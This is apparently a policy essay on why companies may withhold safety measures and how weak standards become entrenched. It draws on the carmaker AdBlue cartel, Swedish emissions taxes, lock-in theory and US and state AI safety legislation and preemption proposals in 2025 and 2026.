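German carmakers are the clearest case of companies holding back a working safeguard. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue. According to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021), the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had the technology to cut emissions below the legal limit and colluded to restrict its use. OCCRP's *EU Fines VW, BMW $1B for Antitrust Violations* reports that they colluded at technical meetings between June 2009 and October 2014. Volkswagen agreed to pay €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

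The case shows that companies sometimes hide what they can do, but it doesn't show that the carmakers feared a stricter limit. They may only have wanted to save money on equipment. It also suggests that a company will find it hard to keep holding back unless its competitors do the same, since the carmakers would have had little reason to collude if none had been tempted to offer a cleaner car.

Sweden provides better evidence that regulators respond to good performance by asking for more. It taxes nitrogen oxide emissions nationally, while local regulators negotiate an emissions limit with each plant. The tax gives a plant a reason to go below its limit if it can do so cheaply, and the regulator can then see that lower emissions were possible. Ambec and Coria (2021), in *The informational value of environmental taxes*, found that regulators revised limits more often, and more strictly, for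 firms paying the tax than for exempt firms. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as size, and the finding does not show that any firm held back to avoid a stricter limit.

In Ambec and Coria's model, firms hide when going further would save them only a little tax. Firms with much lower costs still cut their emissions, because hiding would mean giving up too much. If the same is true of AI, companies will be most secretive about measures that benefit them only slightly, and outsiders will still see the ones that benefit them a lot.

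Other evidence is weaker. Puller cites analysts who said American car emission standards were delayed by several years in the 1970s because carmakers were deliberately slow to develop new technology. California later postponed its electric car requirements several times because few suitable cars were commercially feasible, and some advocates accused carmakers of suppressing fuel cells. In such cases a regulator cannot easily tell whether a company is unable or unwilling to develop the technology. Whirlpool did the opposite, investing heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbying for stricter rules. An executive at its competitor Maytag complained that Whirlpool was trying to use regulation to its advantage.

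### Why an AI company might promise less than it does

There is little direct evidence that AI companies hide safety measures to avoid having to keep them, but some rules give them a reason to promise less. California's SB 53 holds large developers to their own published frameworks, and Illinois will send auditors to check compliance.

A company that never wants to break a promise can promise only what it manages on its worst release. Suppose it tests nine models out of ten for six weeks, but has time for only three on the tenth. If it promises six weeks, it will break that promise on one release in ten, so its lawyers will probably advise it to promise three. A regulator who based a standard on published promises would then think three weeks was normal, although the company's average is 5.7.

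American air pollution rules avoid this because they are based on what plants actually emit. AI regulators could similarly rely on test reports and audits, which would show that six weeks of testing is usually feasible. But a company that expected regulators to require six weeks would have a reason to leave the length of its tests out of its reports.

### Why it might not declare a threshold crossed

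Danger thresholds can create a stronger incentive, because a company that says its model has crossed one may have to pay for expensive safeguards or stop work. Anthropic gave this as one reason for the third version of its policy. According to Williams and Freund, the company argued that the old policy had given it an incentive not to declare higher thresholds crossed, which could mislead people about the risk. They point out that using the old policy's escape clause would have similarly tempted Anthropic to argue that its model added little to the danger even if it added a lot.

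Anthropic and OpenAI have both accepted burdens of this kind. In 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a model that it had not shown to be over the threshold, and in 2026 OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached its critical level for hacking. Anthropic's rule helped because it required the safeguards in case of doubt, so a company under such a rule gains nothing by avoiding tests that might show its model is over the threshold.

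Another way to encourage honesty is to require less of a company when its model crosses a threshold. Under Anthropic's old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 dropped both the threshold and the requirement. It kept a higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one, and tied it to the nonbinding goals in the company's safety roadmap. Anthropic now has less reason to deny that a model has crossed the threshold, but outsiders also get less protection when it admits that one has.

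### Waiting for someone else to experiment

A company may also hold back because it would rather learn from a rival's mistakes than its own. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this with two identical firms over two periods. Each firm can release its AI system immediately, which reveals whether it is safe, or test it privately and decide in the second period whether to release it. The private test never labels a safe system dangerous but sometimes misses a dangerous one. The two systems may share the same flaws, so a firm can learn about its own system from its rival's release. A firm that releases first keeps more than half the market if its rival joins later.

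The table shows their model's expected profit for each firm when the two systems are either both safe or both dangerous, with a 60 percent chance of danger. A safe market is worth 1,000 in each period, and a dangerous release costs 1,000 in liability, which the firms split if they release together.

| First-period choices | First mover keeps 60%; test catches 75% of dangers | First mover keeps 80%; test catches 85% of dangers |
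|---|---|---|
| Both release | 100 each | 100 each |
| One releases, the other waits | 40 for the first, 160 for the other | 120 for the first, 80 for the other |
| Both wait | 69 each | 117 each |

In the first case, each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does. So both wait and earn a combined 138, when they would have earned 200 if either had gone first. In the second case, each does better by releasing, so both release and earn 100, when they would have earned 117 by waiting. Choi and colleagues call this outcome a race to the bottom. A larger first-mover advantage makes it more likely. Similar technology can worsen either problem.

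These totals count only the firms' profits. If a dangerous system would do enormous harm to other people, the model implies that society is usually better off when both firms wait and test. A company that lets its rival release a risky product first may therefore be doing the right thing for selfish reasons.

Waiting for a rival to try a new safeguard is more harmful, because if everyone waits, nobody learns whether it works. The model does not cover this directly because its firms cannot spend money to make their systems safer. It also assumes that danger is apparent immediately and that a firm can withdraw a bad system without further harm. The second assumption fails for a system whose weights people have already downloaded.

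Waiting can save a company money on safeguards. A rival that did nothing while Anthropic improved its classifiers against dangerous requests can now skip the expensive first version.

### What makes companies show their safeguards

A company that hides a good safeguard gets no credit for it from customers or the public. This matters most to companies whose customers ask about safety before they buy. Concern for its reputation can also push a company to pursue goals that are too ambitious for a binding promise. Anthropic says that missing the goals in its roadmap would "reflect poorly" on the company, according to Williams and Freund.

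Liability gives companies another reason to use the safeguards they have already built. The owner of the tugboat T.J. Hooper lost partly because working radios were cheap and available, and a developer that had built a safeguard and left it switched off would probably look worse. But liability can also be too high. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a single firm releases its system at the right time for society if its liability equals the total harm divided by 1 + C, where C is consumers' benefit divided by the firm's profit. If the harm would be $10 billion and consumers gain as much as the firm does, the firm's liability should be $5 billion. A firm that had to pay the full $10 billion would be too cautious, because it would bear all the harm but receive only half the benefit.

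Companies also need their employees' cooperation to keep a safeguard secret. Staff can object, leave for a competitor or speak publicly. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, published a resignation letter saying that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". The letter shows that staff can draw attention to a problem but do not always win the argument inside the company.

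Competition may help more. In laboratory experiments on pay and output, *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects, which competition almost eliminated whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. The comparison with AI is loose, because a company cannot change regulators as easily as a worker can change employers. Competitors can also agree to hold back, as the German carmakers did at their technical meetings. Any body in which AI companies jointly write safety standards, including the one that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, could give them the same opportunity.

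Regulators can also reward the company that goes first. Ambec and Coria found that a higher pollution tax makes firms more likely to reveal how cheaply they can cut emissions, because hiding it then costs them more. Regulators could instead wait before turning a demonstration into a requirement, much as Congress did when it left recent leaders out of its air pollution averages. In the earlier example where the firm gains nothing from rivals' costs, a one-year delay would reduce its later cost from 6s to 4s, so it would demonstrate the safeguard whenever s was below three quarters instead of one half. But other firms could then go without the safeguard for another year.

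## When does a weak measure become the standard instead of a strong one?

A weak measure can become the standard because it spreads first. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how this happens in a 1989 paper on competing technologies. Unlike the threshold model of six firms, where each firm decided whether to adopt a single practice, Arthur's model has adopters choose between two options, each of which becomes more attractive as more people use it.

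### How the worse option can win

Suppose adopters arrive one at a time, in random order. Half of them value option A at 10 and option B at 6, and the other half value A at 6 and B at 10. Each option is also worth 1 more for every earlier adopter, perhaps because more consultants understand it and more customers recognise it. Someone who prefers B therefore compares

10 + (earlier adopters of B) with 6 + (earlier adopters of A)

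and chooses A once it leads by more than 4. People who prefer A were going to choose it anyway, so from then on everybody does and its lead keeps growing. On average, one option or the other reaches this point after 25 adopters.

B can lose even if most adopters prefer it. If 60 percent do, A wins about 12 percent of the time. Leaving aside the gain from earlier adopters, the total value to 100 adopters split this way is 760 if they all use A, compared with 840 if they all use B.

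A head start makes this much more likely. If three people adopt A before B exists, A's chance of winning rises from 12 percent to 43 percent, and if five do, A always wins. The weaker version of a safety practice is often ready first. For example, a company can write a document about testing long before it can build a good test.

Reversing the outcome also becomes more expensive with time. A newcomer who prefers B needs a subsidy of more than 6 to choose it when A leads by 12 adopters to 2, and more than 24 when A leads by 30 to 2.

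### Is lock-in common?

Economists call this outcome lock-in, and they disagree about how often it leaves people with a worse option. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that QWERTY had won because typists trained on it and employers bought the machines typists knew. Hardly anyone switched to the rival layout that August Dvorak patented in 1936, although in US Navy experiments that David cited, its greater speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

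Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this story in 1990, arguing that the Navy experiments were badly designed and that Dvorak may have been involved in them. They also pointed to a 1956 government study which found that retraining typists was not worth the cost. More generally, they argued that if a better option is worth more than the cost of switching, somebody can profit by paying for the switch, so costly mistakes should rarely last.

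"The Fable of the Keys" gives good reason to doubt that QWERTY kept out a better keyboard. Its general argument, that people will switch to a better standard if the benefits are large enough, applies less well to safety. A typist who learns a faster keyboard benefits, and so does the employer. When an AI developer replaces a weak test with a strong one, much of the benefit goes to strangers who will never pay for it. An insurer or a large customer might pay for some of the switch, but probably not all of it.

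Weak safety measures that become standard are sometimes replaced and sometimes kept. American carmakers eventually replaced lap belts with three-point belts in the front seats, while the card industry still has its password rules. AI companies often revise their own frameworks, so weak measures in them can still be replaced. Contracts and laws are harder to change because more people have to agree.

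Five conditions make a weak standard more likely:

- Outsiders can check a practice's form but not its substance.
- The requirement follows average practice.
- Compliance shields a company from stricter demands.
- People settle on the practice before they have evidence about it.
- The risk grows faster than anyone revises the standard.

### Outsiders can check only the form

A company gains little from a thorough safety document if readers cannot tell it from a thin one. Suppose a thin document costs 1 and a thorough one costs 5. Every reader gives the thin document credit worth 4. The thorough document gets 12 from readers who can judge quality and 4 from those who cannot. It is the better investment only if more than half of its readers can judge quality.

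xAI's framework shows how little a company can write and still comply with the law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, describes it as a bare-bones document that covers the company's practices in cursory terms. Bullock thinks it satisfies California's SB 53 anyway, and sees no realistic way for the state to demand the level of detail that xAI's competitors provide.

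The best argument for checking only a document's form is that the check is easy and its result is predictable. Anyone can confirm that a document exists, but an official who judges its quality may be slow or mistaken, or may favour one company's methods.

Independent auditors could check the substance, but Illinois will let AI companies pay their own auditors. Bullock expects these auditors to compete by causing their customers as little trouble as possible. A public body could counter this by licensing auditors and setting minimum requirements for an audit. Audits also need consequences, and Bullock points out that one draft federal bill would have penalised a company for not hiring an auditor but did not clearly require it to act on the findings.

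### The requirement follows average practice

When a rule sets the standard at average industry practice, the standard reflects what the slowest companies do as well as what the leaders do. SB 53 comes close to such a rule with its reference to "industry-consensus best practices".

How much this matters depends on how often someone updates the requirement. Suppose four companies score 20 for safety and a fifth scores 60, so the average is 28. If a regulator makes everyone meet the average, the four rise to 28 and the new average is 34.4. Each update closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so the four companies get about halfway to the leader after three updates. That takes three years if the updates are yearly and fifteen if they come every five years. A rule based on the median would never rise, because the median would stay at 20.

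Defenders of average-based rules can argue that the average shows what an ordinary company can afford. Basing the rule on the leading company might ruin smaller firms, and it gives the leader a reason to hide what it can do.

A regulator could meet both objections by requiring the leader's practice after a delay and asking less of small developers. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, varies its requirements with a developer's size, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Obernolte's office. One sponsor said the bill ties coverage to spending on AI research and development, so it reaches only a handful of companies.

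### Compliance shields a company from stricter demands

A minimum requirement can become a maximum if meeting it protects a company from lawsuits, or if a national law overrides stricter local ones. In both cases, a company that spends more to exceed the minimum gets no extra legal protection.

In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a federal rule phasing in air bags blocked a lawsuit over a car that had none. In 2011, it let the Williamson family's lawsuit over a lap belt go ahead, so whether a federal rule protects a carmaker from such lawsuits depends on what the rule was meant to achieve.

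The argument for shielding compliant companies from liability is that they may see less point in following the rules if they can still lose a lawsuit after following every one. Legislators could compromise by treating compliance as evidence of care that a plaintiff can rebut. Regulators can also decline to approve a particular method, as the FTC did with login codes sent by text message.

### The fight over a federal override

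The United States has no federal law that sets safety requirements for frontier AI, but politicians have repeatedly proposed preempting, or overriding, the state laws.

| Date | Proposal | Federal requirements | Effect on state laws | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Ten-year moratorium | Almost none | Blocks most laws aimed specifically at AI | Congress dropped it |
| March 2026 | White House recommendations | A light national standard | Overrides laws that impose "undue burdens" | Advice to Congress |
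| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a draft | Frameworks, model cards, incident reports, licensed auditors | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | Sponsors revised it |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Similar, with tiers by company size | Sets one national standard for transparency, audits and reporting of catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House |
| September 2026 | Senate negotiators' plan | A duty to prevent catastrophic risks; power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws | Talks stalled |

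According to CSIS, President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 without waiting for Congress. The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined ways to withhold federal money from states whose laws the administration considers onerous.

Supporters of an override make three main arguments. One is that AI development crosses state borders. The White House calls it "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The White House's recommendations would still let states enforce general laws, such as those against fraud, and decide how their own agencies use AI.

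Supporters also say that a single rule would spare companies the cost of complying with fifty. The saving would be small now, since only three states have frontier AI laws and those laws are nearly identical, but it would grow if states passed more divergent laws.

The most persuasive argument is that the federal government can do things states can't. Bullock argues that only the federal government has the expertise and resources for complex national security work. The Illinois law calls for auditors with "demonstrated competence" but gives no state agency explicit power to define that term. The June draft would have let federal officials set rules for auditors and minimum quality standards for frameworks and model cards. But Bullock judged that the draft as written would do more harm than good because its override was too broad.

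The draft covered any state law "specifically regulating" AI development. Bullock expects courts to consider a state law's effects as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling certain pork because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid the override by regulating the sale of a model if developers could comply only by training it differently. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have overridden part of a Texas law against building AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and might have overridden several states' rules on chatbots for children.

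The larger loss might be state laws not yet written. Bullock expects states to respond to growing risks by passing laws that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026, and the draft would have blocked such laws from 2027 to 2029. The three-year limit offers some protection, but Congress could renew the ban.

Whether a federal law that overrides state laws weakens protection depends heavily on how fast the states would otherwise have moved. Suppose state laws now provide 40 units of protection and the federal law would raise that to 50. If the states would have added 10 a year, they would have passed the federal level in the second year and reached 70 in the third. If they would have added only 2 a year, they would still be at 46 after three years, and the country would be better off with the federal law. It is unclear so far how fast states would move, since Illinois went further than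 California but New York weakened its own law to resemble California's.

### Would SB 53 work as a national standard?

A federal law could copy SB 53 and override all other state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supports stronger AI regulation, calls SB 53 a good first step but argues that it would be "woefully inadequate" as a national standard, citing four gaps.

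The law has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement relies on whistleblowers, journalists and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. It also sets no minimum for what companies must commit to. In ARI's example, a company could write that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant.

The other two gaps matter more at the national level. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct SB 53 fairly easily, while Congress can take years to amend a law even when most members agree. SB 53 also provides no emergency powers. ARI notes that if a company discovers that a model already on sale poses a substantial catastrophic risk, the law does not require it to reduce that risk. The company would have to act only if it had chosen to promise this in its own framework.

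Governor Newsom, who signed SB 53, reportedly said that it "does a little, not enough". Supporters could reply that the law at least exists, and that a national version would cover developers in states that have no such law. This is a good argument for a national minimum, but not for taking away states' power to go further.

Later federal proposals fill some of these gaps. The FRONTIER Act includes independent audits and enforcement powers, and the Senate plan would let the government stop a model's release, subject to a challenge in federal court. Under the 2026 proposals, the states would get federal requirements stronger than most of their own in exchange for giving up their powers, whereas in 2025 they would have gotten almost nothing.

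Campaigners disagree about whether this is enough. Nat Purser of the audit nonprofit AVERI praised the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would still override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, called it "only the first step". But if it set a single national standard for audits, states probably could not go further on audits themselves. Illinois could require audits in 2026 only because no such standard existed.

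An override could be much narrower. Bullock would accept one that cancelled only the state laws on catastrophic risk that a federal law replaced. Congress could instead set a minimum and let states exceed it, as Kesari recommends for data breaches. It could also make the override lapse unless a federal agency has recently updated the standard, which would give companies that want a single rule a reason to support updates.

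### Where the proposals stand

The Senate talks involved the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that they disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had published no text. They were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said any committee work on the bill would have to wait until after the November election.

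Democrats won control of both chambers in that election. Bills expire if they do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it.

Democrats have no single position on AI. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split in June between members who wanted a compromise and those who wanted sweeping regulation. In October, one House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

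AI has also become an issue in the contest to lead the Senate Democrats. Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates asking for a plan that would support outside evaluation and consider banning AI systems that improve themselves (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer, responded with a plan that includes mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). A federal law that broadly overrides state laws but sets weak requirements therefore looks less likely than in 2025. But President Trump can veto a bill, so any law will probably still involve a trade between federal requirements and state powers.

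### The practice comes before the evidence

People often have to choose a safety practice before anyone knows whether it works. This becomes a problem when auditors, contracts and training courses adopt the first guess, as they did with regular password changes. If every company then follows the same practice, researchers have nothing to compare it with, so they can't gather the evidence that could correct the mistake.

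Waiting for evidence before adopting a precaution also has drawbacks. Researchers could learn from decades of crash records only because carmakers had already put seat belts in cars. For a severe risk, an untested precaution may be much better than none.

A better approach is to adopt the practice while planning to replace it. A legislature can give a requirement an expiry date and make companies report the results legislators need to judge it, such as how many dangerous requests a safeguard stopped and how many it missed. It can also let states or companies try different methods. The June draft put its three-year limit on the override, but a limit on the requirements themselves would have done more to remove a bad practice. A good requirement could also expire if legislators can't agree to renew it, so an agency should probably be able to extend one that the evidence supports.

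### The risk outgrows the standard

A strong standard can become weak if it stays the same while the risk it addresses grows. If a risk grows by 50 percent a year, it is 7.6 times its original size after five years, so a company that fully complies with a five-year-old rule may be addressing only a small part of the danger.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model because of the model's hacking abilities. Bullock writes that the order in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public, and that officials had to improvise with powers meant for other purposes. CSIS also observes that existing voluntary frameworks did not provide for such a model.

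Frequent changes also do harm. Companies can't plan for rules that change every few months, and an agency that can quickly tighten a standard can usually loosen it just as quickly. Bullock notes that the current commerce secretary has generally been sceptical about AI safety concerns.

ARI recommends letting an agency change which models and developers a law covers, and which incidents they must report, without returning to Congress. The agency could also review the rules on fixed dates and after a serious incident or a large jump in capability. The Senate plan combines a power to block a model with a right to go to court, which would let officials act quickly in an emergency while limiting mistakes.

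### Did voluntary frameworks crowd out stronger rules?

Some people who want stronger regulation blame voluntary safety frameworks for its absence. They argue that the frameworks absorbed much of the AI safety field's talent and money, which could have helped win stronger laws, and that the frameworks let politicians believe the problem was under control. Defenders reply that stronger laws had too little support to pass, and that modest rules give later legislators something to build on.

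Safety frameworks, meaning tests for dangerous capabilities and the commitments based on them, clearly took considerable effort, but critics have not shown that they took most of the field's talent and funding. Some critics guess that the share was more than half, but nobody has published a good count, and others point out that a lot of research on making models safer continued at the same time. Even for METR, estimates of how many staff came from other safety work range from two or three to about half, depending on whether part-time projects and previous grantmaking count.

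**Critics also argue that those resources could have won stronger laws.** This is harder to establish, because people who are good at testing models may not be good at persuading legislators. Tests can also help the case for regulation by giving legislators evidence of danger. The critics' best evidence is that politicians were paying attention in 2023, when, according to CSIS, OpenAI itself openly called for licensing powerful models. A campaign for licensing might have done well then, but there is no way to test that now.

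Stronger laws had support in California, where only the governor's veto stopped SB 1047. They had much less in Washington, where the Trump administration opposed state regulation from the start and Congress spent part of 2025 debating whether to ban it for ten years.

Support in Washington then grew quickly in 2026, mainly because of what AI models could do. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, a senior White House adviser said the administration was studying an order under which models would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe", but the order it issued in June was voluntary. Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, also cited Mythos as a reason for federal legislation. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that by September, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders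 for a vote on their own AI bill.

Defenders can say this shows that politicians were unwilling to act until they saw the danger, while critics can say that with more preparation, a stronger bill would have been ready when they did. Polls do not settle the disagreement either. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, but people who want a published framework and people who want a ban on superintelligence could both have said yes.

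There is some evidence that companies' frameworks made the problem look solved. SB 53 largely wrote existing company practice into law, and New York then moved towards SB 53. New York's change looks like an example of Arthur's model, with a modest law becoming more attractive because another state already had it. But SB 1047 was built around a safety protocol much like the companies' frameworks, so the same idea also supported a much stronger bill.

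Defenders of modest rules argue that they lead to stronger ones, and their best evidence is what followed California's SB 53. Illinois followed the law closely and added audits. Bullock found that the June federal draft copied some of SB 53's transparency provisions almost word for word, then added licensed auditors and federal power to set minimum standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group still thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

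Weak early measures have so far led to more disclosure and auditing, but not to laws that limit what companies may develop. Many critics wanted such limits, and the early promises to pause seemed to offer them. Members of Congress have now proposed shutdown requirements and a pause, but more in response to recent incidents than to company frameworks. The case for starting with weak measures would also be much weaker if Congress broadly overrode state laws, because states could no longer build on them.

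### Applying the five conditions

Cybersecurity has both a strong standard, Google's deadline for fixing software flaws, and a weak one, password rules. In all three AI practices, outsiders see more of the form than the substance. The practices differ more in whether anyone has specified their content. Red-teaming methods still vary so much that a poor one has had little chance to become compulsory, while several laws already specify what a framework must cover.

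| Condition | Cybersecurity | Safety frameworks | Model cards | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can check only the form | Yes for password rules; no for deadlines to fix flaws | Mostly: the promises are public, but the conduct often is not | Mostly: a card is easy to find and hard to judge | Yes: companies often withhold who tested what, and for how long |
| The requirement follows average practice | Not always: the FTC copied New York, a strict early adopter | Partly in California; less so under the EU's "state of the art" rule | Partly: SB 53 requires a report but sets no minimum quality | Not yet: developers have no shared requirement |
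| Compliance shields companies from stricter demands | Rarely: states could add to their breach laws | Possible under a federal override | Possible under a federal override | Possible if a national audit standard blocks stricter state ones |
| The practice comes before the evidence | Yes for password changes | Yes: nobody has shown that frameworks prevent severe harm | Partly: researchers have studied what cards contain more than what they achieve | Partly: testing finds real flaws, but methods are unsettled |
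| The risk outgrows the standard | Increasingly: AI shortens the time attackers need | Yes: models have advanced faster than the tests for danger thresholds | Less: each major model can get a new card, though old test results lose value | Yes: some tests take longer than the gap between models |
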